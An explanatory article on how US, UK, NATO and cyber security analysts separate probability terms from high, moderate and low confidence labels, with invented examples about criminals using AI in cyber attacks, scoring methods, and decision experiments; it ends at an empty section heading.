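# How Intelligence-Style Assessments Grade Confidence in Emerging AI Threats, and How Well the Grades Hold Up

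## What is a confidence label, and how does it differ from a probability?

Intelligence analysts work from partial and sometimes deceptive information, so their judgements are uncertain. Agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom ask them to express that uncertainty in two ways. A likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, given in words such as "likely" or as a number. A confidence label rates how sound the basis for the judgement is, as high, moderate or low. Companies that report on cyber attacks and the misuse of AI have borrowed much of this vocabulary, and the labels now appear on judgements about threats that are only a few years old.

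Here is an invented judgement of that sort:

> A criminal group will probably use a freely downloadable AI model to shut down a European hospital network within the next twelve months. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on two posts in a criminal forum and one earlier attack in which the role of AI is unclear.

The word "probably" gives the likelihood. In US usage it means 55 to 80%, so a hospital director should expect such an attack somewhere in Europe, though a year without one would not be surprising. The second sentence describes the evidence behind those odds, which is thin, without changing the odds themselves. If the police found tomorrow that a bored teenager had written both posts, the analysts might drop their estimate to 30%. If the analysts had instead read the group's messages for months and watched it rehearse, they might still write "probably", since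 the group could lose its nerve or get caught. But they would have high confidence in that judgment, and one more report would barely change their estimate.

Low confidence is not the same as low probability, although in everyday speech "I'm confident it will rain" just means that rain is likely. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" beneath an estimate of likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012) illustrates stability with a coin. An analyst should have high confidence that the chance of heads is one in two, because a closer look at the coin would change that estimate very little. The paper also uses the question, still open at the time, of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria during 2012. An analyst with plenty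 of good evidence on both sides and an analyst with very little evidence might both put the odds at about even. Only the second should expect the next report to change the estimate much, and a policymaker who knows this may choose to wait for that report.

### Two tables of estimative terms

The US and UK governments each publish a table that ties each estimative term to a range of probabilities. The US table is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all US intelligence agencies. The document is usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The UK table is called the Probability Yardstick.

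| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
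| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The same word can mean different probabilities in the US and the UK. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45% in the US table but only about 25 to 35% in the UK one. An analyst who puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 42% would have to call it "unlikely" under the US table and a "realistic possibility" under the UK one, and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases. The UK table, unlike the US one, also has gaps between its ranges, so an estimate of exactly 50% has no UK term.

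Both the UK and US scales handle very unlikely events poorly. Before the current tables existed, Friedman and Zeckhauser complained that "remote" or even "less than five percent" could mean odds of one in a hundred or one in a million. For a threat that could kill thousands of people, that difference may decide whether anyone should act. The lowest UK band still has this defect. The lowest US band begins at 1%, so the US scale has no term for anything rarer.

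The UK government prefers words to numbers because, it says, a figure such as 55% would look too precise when most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue instead that an analyst has to have a rough number in mind to pick the right word from the table, so the analyst may as well report it and use the statement of confidence to tell the reader how rough it is. That seems right, although it relies heavily on the confidence statement.

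### Keeping the two apart in writing

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. A hurried reader may take "high" as a comment on the danger, or may not know whether it strengthens "unlikely" or describes the sources behind it. The analyst must instead write two sentences, as in the hospital example, first stating how likely the event is and then how well supported that judgment is.

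The rule does not cover a common kind of sentence that gives a confidence level but no estimative term, such as "We judge with high confidence that the group has acquired the model". The reader never learns the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser found this form throughout the key judgements, or main conclusions, of the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. (A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is a formal joint judgement of the US agencies on one question.) Its introductory pages explained the difference between likelihood and confidence correctly, but the key judgements then used "confidence" 19 times to convey how likely a statement was to be true. They never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same prediction. When the drafters wrote "with moderate confidence" that Tehran had not restarted its weapons programme, a reader could not tell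 whether they put the chance of a restart nearer 20% or 60%.

The same estimate called it "unlikely" that Iran would be able to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser list four more specific statements that fit this wording: a 10% chance or a 40% chance, each with either low or high confidence. A government might reasonably plan differently for each.

Confidence and probability are not fully independent, however. In 2024 ODNI released a critical paper on confidence levels, written in 2019 for a research series of the National Intelligence University. It contrasts two invented forecasts about an invasion of "Freedonia" by "Sylvania". The paper accepts a forecast that Sylvania "probably" will invade, with moderate confidence, but treats a forecast that it "almost certainly" will invade, with low confidence, as nonsense, presumably because nobody should assign a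 95% probability on poor evidence. It is hard to say how high a probability must be before low confidence stops making sense. Friedman and Zeckhauser accepted low confidence in a 10% chance that Iran succeeds, which is the same as a 90% chance that it fails. The ODNI paper concludes, more harshly, that the same factors matter equally for both measures, and that this leaves analysts and readers unsure what a confidence level adds.

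### How the labels arose

Likelihood words came under scrutiny long before confidence labels did. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a National Intelligence Estimate from March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for, he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow members of the board that had approved the wording, and their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

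Kent's remedy was a chart with five bands, each with a margin on either side: "almost certain" at about 93%, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%. He wanted analysts to choose their words from it. Some colleagues laughed, others objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. He also saw that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound negligible when it is highly significant, a problem the modern tables share.

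Kent's essay has no scale of confidence. The closest it comes is his advice to reserve the word "possible", without modifiers, for important matters where the evidence would not support any odds. An analyst today might give the same matter a rough probability and low confidence.

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried a system that graded probability and confidence separately (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). Its analysts put percentages in the text for the probability of a judgement and the letters A, B or C for high, medium or low confidence in the source material. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters. By July the DIA had dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its main products. The low response rate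 makes the survey weak evidence, but it is an early sign of a lasting pattern in which readers understand the purpose of a probability much better than the purpose of a confidence label.

High, moderate and low confidence labels became more common in US estimates between 2000 and 2002, but they still had no clear definitions. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, whose main conclusions proved wrong, used them. After that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which provided for regular reviews of intelligence products. Reviewers were to check, among other things, whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence" in their judgements. With this wording, the law did not treat uncertainty and confidence as separate things to report.

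The first version of ICD 203 followed in June 2007. It told analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the levels. According to the 2019 paper released by ODNI, most agencies settled on the same three labels but disagreed about the criteria for them. Complaints from senior readers led Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, to issue guidance in 2013 that put probability and confidence in separate statements. The revised ICD 203 of January 2015 adopted that separation as the one-sentence rule. The revision assigned percentages to the likelihood terms but still did not define high, moderate or low confidence. It listed some factors that may count toward confidence, such as the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Agencies were still rewriting their guidance in late 2018, and according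 to the 2019 paper, it was fair to ask whether they should use confidence levels at all.

ICD 203 still applies to US analysts. In April 2026 ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, its public list of rules, included ICD 203 under a notice that all such policies were under review. That autumn the DIA published guidance on judging an enemy's will to fight, which directs analysts to follow ICD 203, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*. Daily practice may be looser. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, though this is one person's recollection and not a count. In the UK, PHIA, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, asks analysts to use the probability yardstick and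 to rate confidence by a separate method.

### How to score a probability

Anyone can check a probability once the outcome is known, which gives it a practical advantage over a label. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A single forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

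The squaring matters because simpler scoring methods reward analysts for overstating their confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an analyst who believes there is a 60% chance that al-Assad stays in power. If her managers count correct forecasts, she does best to say he will certainly stay, which earns 0.6 points on average. If they instead gave her as many points as the probability she had placed on the actual outcome, her honest 60% would earn only 0.52 on average, so she would still do better to claim certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her honest 60% has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a claim of certainty.

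A forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. Suppose seven of ten possible attacks occur. A forecaster who says 70% for every one has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. Another, who says 90% for the seven that occur and 20% for the three that do not, discriminates perfectly and scores 0.019. She may be underconfident, meaning that her probabilities were less extreme than her record would justify, but ten cases are far too few to show that.

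A confidence label does not affect a forecast's Brier score. If the hospital attack takes place, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 whether the analysts had low or high confidence in it. ICD 203 does not state how often high-confidence judgements should prove true, so no single outcome can contradict the label. An investigator can, however, collect many judgements that carry both a probability and a label, and check whether the high-confidence probabilities have better Brier scores and shift less as new evidence comes in.

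## How is a high, moderate or low label chosen?

No outcome can prove a confidence label wrong, so its meaning depends almost entirely on how analysts choose it. The UK government has published the outline of a procedure for choosing a label. US agencies, NATO, the Canadian military and the cyber security industry have their own definitions, which are not all based on the same factors.

### The UK rating

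UK analysts choose an Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) using an evaluation tool from PHIA. The tool has three categories, according to the UK government's 2025 guidance. "Information base" covers the sources behind an assessment, "analytical rigour" covers what the analysts did with them, and "complexity and volatility" covers the subject, including how quickly it is changing.

The guidance gives little more detail about each category, but the analytical standards PHIA published the same day describe good practice more fully. Under these standards, analysts should consider how complete their source coverage is, how reliable and credible each source is, how old the information is, and whether someone may be hiding facts or planting false ones. They should also tell readers which sources matter most to the key judgements and which important gaps remain. Age matters a great deal for AI, because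 even an honest and careful report of what criminals could do with the models of eighteen months ago may be nearly useless as a guide to what they can do today.

The standards also cover reasoning. Analysts should set out competing explanations, evaluate each one and keep a record of doing so, especially when an unlikely outcome would do great harm. They should separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and work out what would follow if an assumption were false. They should also be able to name an event that would contradict their view. Two teams with the same source reports could therefore deserve different marks for analytical rigour. If a hacker boasts online about an AI tool, for example, one team may take the boast at face value while the other considers whether the hacker was trying to sell the tool.

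A complex or volatile subject can lower a confidence rating even when the analysts have done their work well. A team may have excellent sources on a ceasefire and reason carefully, but a single shot could make its estimate wrong the same day.

A "low" rating can therefore mean poor sources, weak reasoning or an unstable subject, and each calls for a different response. A minister can ask for more collection if the sources are poor, but may have to wait and ask again if the subject is unstable. For this reason, the UK government requires a supporting statement that specifies where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would raise confidence. The invented hospital judgement in the previous section gives only the source of the uncertainty. A full statement would add how far the estimate would fall if the forum posts were a hoax, and that access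 to the group's private messages would help settle the matter.

According to the guidance, a standard process makes the ratings less subjective and more consistent. This is plausible, but the guidance cites no trial in which separate teams graded the same judgement. It also leaves out the tool's detailed criteria and the method for combining the three categories, so an outsider cannot repeat the grading.

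### The US definitions

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces the National Intelligence Estimates, began to explain its terms after Congress passed the 2004 reform law. According to the 2019 paper that ODNI released, the council put a text box called "What We Mean When We Say" in all its products. The 2007 estimate on Iran had a version of it, which defined the levels roughly as follows:

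- **High confidence:** the judgement rests on high-quality information, or the nature of the issue makes a solid judgement possible, or both. The judgement may still be wrong.
- **Moderate confidence:** the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but it is not good enough, or other reporting does not support it well enough, for a higher level.
- **Low confidence:** the information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

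Under these definitions, moderate and low confidence depend entirely on the information. The nature of the issue matters only as a possible reason for choosing "high", so a hard question would not by itself lower the label. The council later removed the clause about the nature of the issue. By January 2017, when it published an assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, it defined high confidence only by high-quality information from multiple sources.

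ODNI's ICD 203 is broader but much less definite. Analysts can base their confidence on the logic of a judgement as well as on the sources and their understanding of the topic. They should also note the causes of uncertainty, such as old information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the issue. They should explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the level of uncertainty. A separate standard lists possible deception among the factors that affect source quality.

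These instructions cover much the same ground as the three UK categories, but the directive does not specify how much each factor should affect the label. An analyst could admit to a shaky assumption and still write "high confidence" because the sources are good. The 2007 version was stricter because it told analysts to link information gaps and significant contrary reporting "logically and consistently" to their confidence levels, an instruction the 2015 text does not repeat.

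In practice, the agencies sometimes give reasons for a label that have nothing to do with sources. In their 2021 estimate on climate change and national security, the US Intelligence Community had moderate confidence in its view of how quickly the energy sector would move away from fossil fuels, explaining that energy systems have historically changed slowly and technological breakthroughs are hard to predict. It was less confident about the years after 2030 because new policies and investment could speed up the transition. It had only low to moderate confidence in its judgements about how the effects of a warmer climate might cascade into threats to US interests, which depend on the choices of many governments. Better informants would not have reduced these uncertainties much. The reasons fit the UK category of complexity and volatility far better than the council's own definitions.

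An annex to the same estimate, which ODNI published, lists, for example, four developments that would change the main judgements. One is a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal followed by large-scale use. Another is military action in the Arctic, especially by a country outside the region, that pushes diplomacy aside. The estimate had judged outright conflict there unlikely, partly because of the harsh conditions, and such action would be a reason to reconsider that judgement.

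The climate estimate also contains labels with a better foundation than intelligence judgements usually have. It cites federal scientists' high confidence in projections of global temperature and moderate confidence in regional projections of extreme weather. A second annex explains that scientists test climate models by starting them several decades in the past and comparing their output with what satellites and other instruments recorded. The models do well on warming across continents and less well on regional detail, so the two labels match a measured difference in accuracy. Judgements about criminals and AI cannot be tested this way because the record is only a few years long.

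### NATO, Canada and the cyber security industry

Under NATO's definitions, analysts may claim high confidence when they have good information from several collection capabilities (such as intercepted messages and satellite images) and can make a clear judgement. Moderate confidence means the evidence is open to more than one interpretation, or is credible and plausible but other evidence does not back it up. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or comes from collection capabilities of dubious reliability.

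In its guidance, the Canadian military's intelligence command bases confidence on the evidence, the number and importance of the assumptions that fill gaps in it, and the strength of the reasoning.

The NATO levels have spread to the private sector through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of teams that respond to cyber attacks. FIRST's *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting* recommends them for cyber threat intelligence (CTI), reports on who is attacking computer systems and how. The levels don't fit this work perfectly, because a military headquarters can combine spies, satellites and intercepts, while a security company may have only the records from its own customers' machines. Even if those records are excellent, the company would struggle to show evidence from several collection capabilities.

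FIRST lets its members give a likelihood and a confidence level in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires, or give only one of the two. It calls giving the confidence level alone the least complex option and favours it for teams that do not want to overwhelm their readers. Its example is a statement that "we assess with moderate confidence" that a named group was responsible for an intrusion. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticised this kind of sentence in the 2007 estimate on Iran because it gives no probability.

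FIRST's advice on choosing a likelihood causes another problem. It lists the evidence, expert opinion and history that should go with each term. "Highly likely" goes with strong, consistent evidence and a long history of similar events, and "unlikely" goes with "limited or weak evidence supporting the outcome". But a low confidence label is supposed to show that the evidence is weak. An analyst who follows this advice will tend to call a new threat unlikely merely because nobody has had time to study it, and may then mark it down again with low confidence for the same reason.

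Other organisations in the field follow the US rules, including the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that works from ICD 203 and its companion directive on sourcing. Some of CIS's material comes from attackers, who have reason to exaggerate. CIS's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* therefore has analysts check a source's record of reliability, its motives, the medium it used, what its claims would imply and the risks of relying on it. Formal scales for grading sources also exist, separate from the confidence label.

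Analysts may apply the same standard inconsistently. The abstract of a 2023 hack.lu talk, *Why does the CTI industry struggle with communicating uncertainties?*, says that even reputable companies sometimes express uncertainty inconsistently within a single report. It adds that the terms can seem abstract to people who came to threat intelligence from technical jobs, where they worked with concrete facts. This is one speaker's view, but the loose definitions make it easy to believe.

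### Where the standards disagree

Every one of these standards counts the quality of the information. They differ in what else they allow to move the label:

| Standard | What the label depends on besides the information |
|---|---|
| NIC, 2007 definitions | The nature of the issue, but only as a reason for "high" |
| NIC, 2017 definitions | Nothing further |
| ICD 203 | The logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic |
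| UK rating | How the analysts examined the information, and how complex and volatile the subject is |
| NATO levels, also used by FIRST | Whether the evidence allows a clear judgement or several interpretations |
| Canadian military | Assumptions and reasoning |

The IPCC (2010), the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, bases confidence on the degree of agreement as well as the evidence.

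According to the 2019 paper released by ODNI, the US agencies all put the main emphasis on the quality of the sources, but only some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The guidance Robert Cardillo issued in 2013 did not resolve these differences. It described analytic confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgement, "primarily reflecting the level of trust placed in the sources", and left some agencies free to decide whether to use confidence levels at all.

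This matters most when agencies disagree in public. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal, while one agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. The single agency may have had better evidence, but it could also have reached "moderate" by looking mainly at its sources, where another agency would stop at "low" after marking down for assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone which of these explains the difference. Both judgments also put a confidence level in the same sentence as "most likely", which ICD 203 tells analysts to avoid.

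The 2019 paper mentions another habit, "what appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products". It gives no count, so this is an informed impression from people inside the system, not a measurement. The habit could arise because an analyst who writes "high" will look foolish if the judgement proves wrong, and one who writes "low" may be asked why the agency published it. "Moderate" avoids both risks. But if most judgements carry the same label, the label does little to help readers tell the well-supported ones from the rest. If agencies keep the labels, the paper suggests clearer criteria for each level.

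### One judgement, three possible labels

An invented example shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Suppose a team of analysts writes:

> It is likely that by 31 December 2027 at least five criminal groups without specialist programmers will have used AI to attack organisations through software flaws less than a day after the flaws became public.

The team has a probability of 70% in mind, which both the US and the UK tables call "likely". The sentence also has the parts that PHIA asks for in a testable judgement, namely a hypothesis, a term of probability and a time limit. The team has three pieces of evidence:

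- Two laboratories, working separately, gave AI models the public descriptions of 50 recent flaws. The models wrote working attack code for most of them within hours.
- Records from three security companies show that attacks on some new flaws now begin within a day. They do not show who wrote the code or whether AI helped.
- Police seized the messages of a criminal group whose members cannot program. The messages show an AI model writing attack code for them, but for a flaw that had been public for three months.

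An analyst applying a rule based mainly on sources would ask whether the information is good and whether the sources support one another. The laboratories, the companies and the police all have reliable records, work independently, and report findings that support the same conclusion. The analyst could defend "high confidence" under the NIC's 2017 definition, which refers to high-quality information from multiple sources.

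Under the UK categories the same file looks less impressive:

| Category | What the analysts find | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Information base | Reliable, recent and independent sources, though none shows the whole event | High |
| Analytical rigour | The team cannot rule out that skilled groups carry out the fast attacks, and it assumes that novices can repeat laboratory results on real networks | Moderate |
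| Complexity and volatility | New AI models appear every few months, their makers may block such requests, and software companies may learn to install fixes faster | Low |

The final label depends on how the team combines the marks. If it averages them, counting high as 3, moderate as 2 and low as 1, the result is 2, or moderate confidence. If it uses the lowest mark, on the grounds that good sources cannot make up for an unstable subject, the result is low confidence. (This arithmetic is an illustration, not PHIA's method.) The team could have published any of the three labels with the same evidence and the same 70%.

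"High" is a fair answer to the question of whether the reports are reliable. It would mislead a bank's head of security who took it to mean that the estimate had settled, since one new model or one new safeguard could move it a long way. The UK categories deal better with that second question, but a bare "moderate" would hide the fact that the sources are very good. The supporting statement has to supply what the label leaves out:

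> We have moderate confidence in this judgement. The information is reliable, but none of it shows an unskilled group attacking through a newly published flaw. We assume that such groups can do on real networks what researchers did in the laboratory. If they cannot, we would put the chance at about 30%. AI models and their safeguards are changing quickly, so we will review the judgement after each major release. Evidence from the devices of a second unskilled group would do most to raise our confidence.

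Small changes to the example affect the standards differently. If the team moves the deadline from the end of 2027 to the end of next month, a label based on sources stays the same, because the sources are as good as before. The UK mark for volatility should improve, because less can change in a month, just as confidence in the climate estimate was higher for the period before 2030 than after it. The probability would fall because the criminals would have less time to act, so the team could be more confident in a lower number.

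Or suppose a rival gang had leaked the messages online, instead of the police recovering them. The rival might have forged them to make its competitor look dangerous and draw police attention to it. An analyst who considers deception would give the messages much less weight, but one who checks only whether the reports agree might miss the problem, because a competent forger would make the messages match the other reports.

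A rule based on sources can also give too low a label. For example, an assessment might judge that a large software company will publish its monthly security fixes on the usual day next month. The only source may be the company's own calendar, which falls short of the several collection capabilities in NATO's definition and the multiple sources in the NIC's 2017 definition. But the company has kept to the schedule for years, and further reporting would hardly change the estimate. The UK category of complexity and volatility would support a high rating here, as would the NIC's 2007 clause about the nature of the issue, which it later dropped.

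## What does confidence tell a decision-maker that a probability does not?

A team that scores its evidence, its reasoning and the volatility of its subject still reports its confidence in a single word. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) argues that one word is too little, because "confidence" mixes three properties of an estimate that affect decisions in different ways.

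Reliability of available evidence is the degree to which an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease because few people have it. Another doctor who has run many tests can give the same answer and defend it without relying on the disease's rarity. Classical decision theory treats the two answers alike if the probability is the same. The difference matters in politics and ethics, because many people think a government needs concrete evidence before it harms someone. Poor reliability is therefore a reason to hold back from a raid or a ban, even a promising one.

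The range of reasonable opinion is how far informed people could differ about the probability. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team hunting him said 95%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. A wide range is a reason to find out why people disagree before acting, and it makes the action harder to defend in public.

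Responsiveness to new information is how much analysts expect their estimate to change if they get more time and money. It bears most directly on whether to act or wait. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to look for other ways to find out who lived there. By the following spring they had run out of feasible ones, and each week of delay raised the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance and leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that change was decisive.

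These three aspects of confidence can point in different directions. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative, and sensible people will disagree about it, so it deserves low confidence on the first two. But another month of study would hardly change the estimate, so a minister gains little by waiting for a better one.

### Two experiments

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions by surveying 223 national security professionals at the US National War College in August 2016. Each respondent read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the probability in each scenario by 15 percentage points (for example, a 60 or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound). They also varied whether analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the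 analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment. Respondents then rated on a seven-point scale whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, and whether the action would be ethically problematic or hard to defend to the public.

All four pieces of information affected the answers. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on support for acting, and the effect of reliability narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information twice as much as it affected any other answer. Disagreement also had its largest effect on that answer, which the researchers had not expected. Where the analysts thought their estimate could still change, average support for delay was above 5 out of 7 whether or not they disagreed. Where they thought it would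 not change, support for delay was 4.3 if they agreed and 5.0 if they disagreed. So officials were more inclined to wait when the analysts disagreed, even if the analysts expected to learn nothing by waiting.

The second experiment tested whether untrained people could rate the three properties separately. A thousand paid online respondents each answered ten political questions drawn from a list of twenty, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. They gave a probability and then rated, on five-point scales, how much reliable information they had, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much their answer might change with further study. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences varied systematically by question. For example, respondents thought their Clinton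 forecasts rested on unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

These results support splitting confidence into parts. They are weaker evidence about the labels agencies use, because nobody in the first experiment saw the words "low confidence", and the second did not check whether the estimates people called changeable later changed more. Duke (2023) did test confidence levels in *Probability and confidence*, and found that participants did not use them correctly in decisions until they learned the source of the analyst's uncertainty.

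### Two analysts who both say 70%

Responsiveness can be quantified. Suppose criminal gangs regularly announce that they have built an AI tool for breaking into banks, and some of them are bluffing. Ruth and Paul track these claims for different banks. Ruth has checked ten claims and found seven genuine, while Paul has checked a hundred and found seventy genuine. Both put the chance that the next claim is genuine at 70%.

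Neither Ruth nor Paul knows the true share of genuine claims. A Beta distribution is a curve that shows how an analyst's belief is spread over the possible values of that share, from 0 to 100%, and it is highest over the most plausible values. Two numbers set its shape and work like a tally of cases for and against. Ruth's belief is Beta(7,3) and Paul's is Beta(70,30). Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the probability that the next claim is genuine, which is 70% for both. But Ruth's curve is wider, with 95% of her belief between shares of about 40% and 93%, compared with about 61% and 79% for Paul.

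Each new case adds one to the tally. If the next three claims all prove to be bluffs, Ruth's belief becomes Beta(7,6) and her estimate falls to 7/13, or 54%. Paul's becomes Beta(70,33), and his estimate falls only to 70/103, or 68%. The table shows every possible result of checking three more claims and the chance each analyst would give it beforehand.

| Genuine claims among the next three | Ruth's new estimate | Chance, by Ruth's belief | Paul's new estimate | Chance, by Paul's belief |
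|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 77% | 38% | 71% | 35% |
| Two | 69% | 38% | 70% | 43% |
| One | 62% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| None | 54% | 5% | 68% | 3% |

Each analyst's possible new estimates, weighted by how likely they are, still average 70%. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that this must be so, because an analyst who expects to say 75% next month should say 75% today. Low confidence means that the estimate may move a long way, but it doesn't indicate the direction.

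### When only the probability matters

Suppose a genuine tool would cost either bank £1 million, and a defence against it costs £650,000. If the banks must decide today, both should buy the defence, because at 70% the expected loss without it is £700,000. The difference between Ruth's and Paul's records doesn't affect that decision.

Friedman and Zeckhauser defend this conclusion with an urn puzzle. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, and you must choose between two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%. Your chance of winning is 60%, the same as if you drew from a single urn with 60% red. Similarly, estimates of "between 40 and 80%" and "60%" should lead to the same action now, if nothing makes one part of the range more plausible than another. Most people still prefer to bet on known odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961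 that this preference leads to a contradiction. Offered one urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles and another with an unknown mix, people will pay extra to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. They are acting as if red and black each had less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible.

A cautious minister may still refuse a gamble with a 60% chance of success, but the reason should be how bad a failure would be. If analysts build that caution into the probability, they will understate the chance of a hoped-for success and overstate the chance of a feared attack, and the reader cannot undo the adjustment.

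The argument is sound when a decision can't be postponed or undone and the person making it has nothing to add to the analyst's estimate, but few decisions are like that. If the banks can safely wait a week while the analysts check three more claims, Ruth's bank should consider it. The defence is worth buying only while the probability is above 65%. Ruth's estimate would drop below that if one or none of the three claims were genuine. By not buying, her bank would then save an expected £35,000 if one were genuine, or £112,000 if none were. Weighted by the chances of those two results, these savings make the checks worth about £11,700 to her bank. The checks are worth nothing to Paul's bank, because his estimate would still be 68% even if all three claims were bluffs.

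The price of the defence matters as much as the analyst's confidence. At £400,000, both banks should buy it regardless of what the checks show, so Ruth's low confidence would not be a reason to wait.

The same reasoning applies when the bank can reverse its choice. If the seller offered a full refund within the week, Ruth's bank could buy now, check the claims and cancel if the checks went badly. The refund clause would be worth up to £11,700 to her bank and nothing to Paul's. Low confidence is therefore a reason to choose measures that a government or company can easily withdraw.

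Even for a decision due today, confidence also matters when the reader has to combine the estimate with other evidence. Suppose an analyst at a third bank has checked ten different claims, found four genuine, and puts the chance at 40%. Pooling her tally with Ruth's gives 11 genuine claims out of 20, or 55%. Pooling it with Paul's gives 74 out of 110, or 67%. A director who hears only "70%" and "40%" cannot tell whether the combined figure should be 55% or 67%. Averaging can also fail when each analyst holds a different piece of evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by putting the chance of a war at 5%. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should probably go above 40%.

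Ruth's estimate is responsive only because there are more claims to check. If the gangs stopped making them, she would be as uncertain as before, but her bank would have nothing to wait for. For this reason Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state how far an estimate could move within a set period. They give three invented forecasts about Abbottabad, each starting at 70%:

- **Nothing more to collect:** after a month of restudying the old evidence, the estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80%.
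- **Small shifts:** there is a 75% chance that it rises to 80%, a 20% chance that it falls to 50%, and a 5% chance of learning that bin Laden is not there.
- **A possible answer:** there is a 35% chance of learning that he is there, a 15% chance of learning that he is not, and a 50% chance that nothing changes.

Waiting is worth least in the first case and most in the last. A label of "moderate confidence" could describe any of them.

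In this 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that meanings of confidence other than responsiveness should have little influence on decisions. By 2018 they thought reliability and disagreement should count too, mainly on ethical and political grounds. The later view fits better with how governments have to justify their actions, although responsiveness is still the only one of the three with a clear value to a decision.

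### Can a judgement be almost certain and low-confidence?

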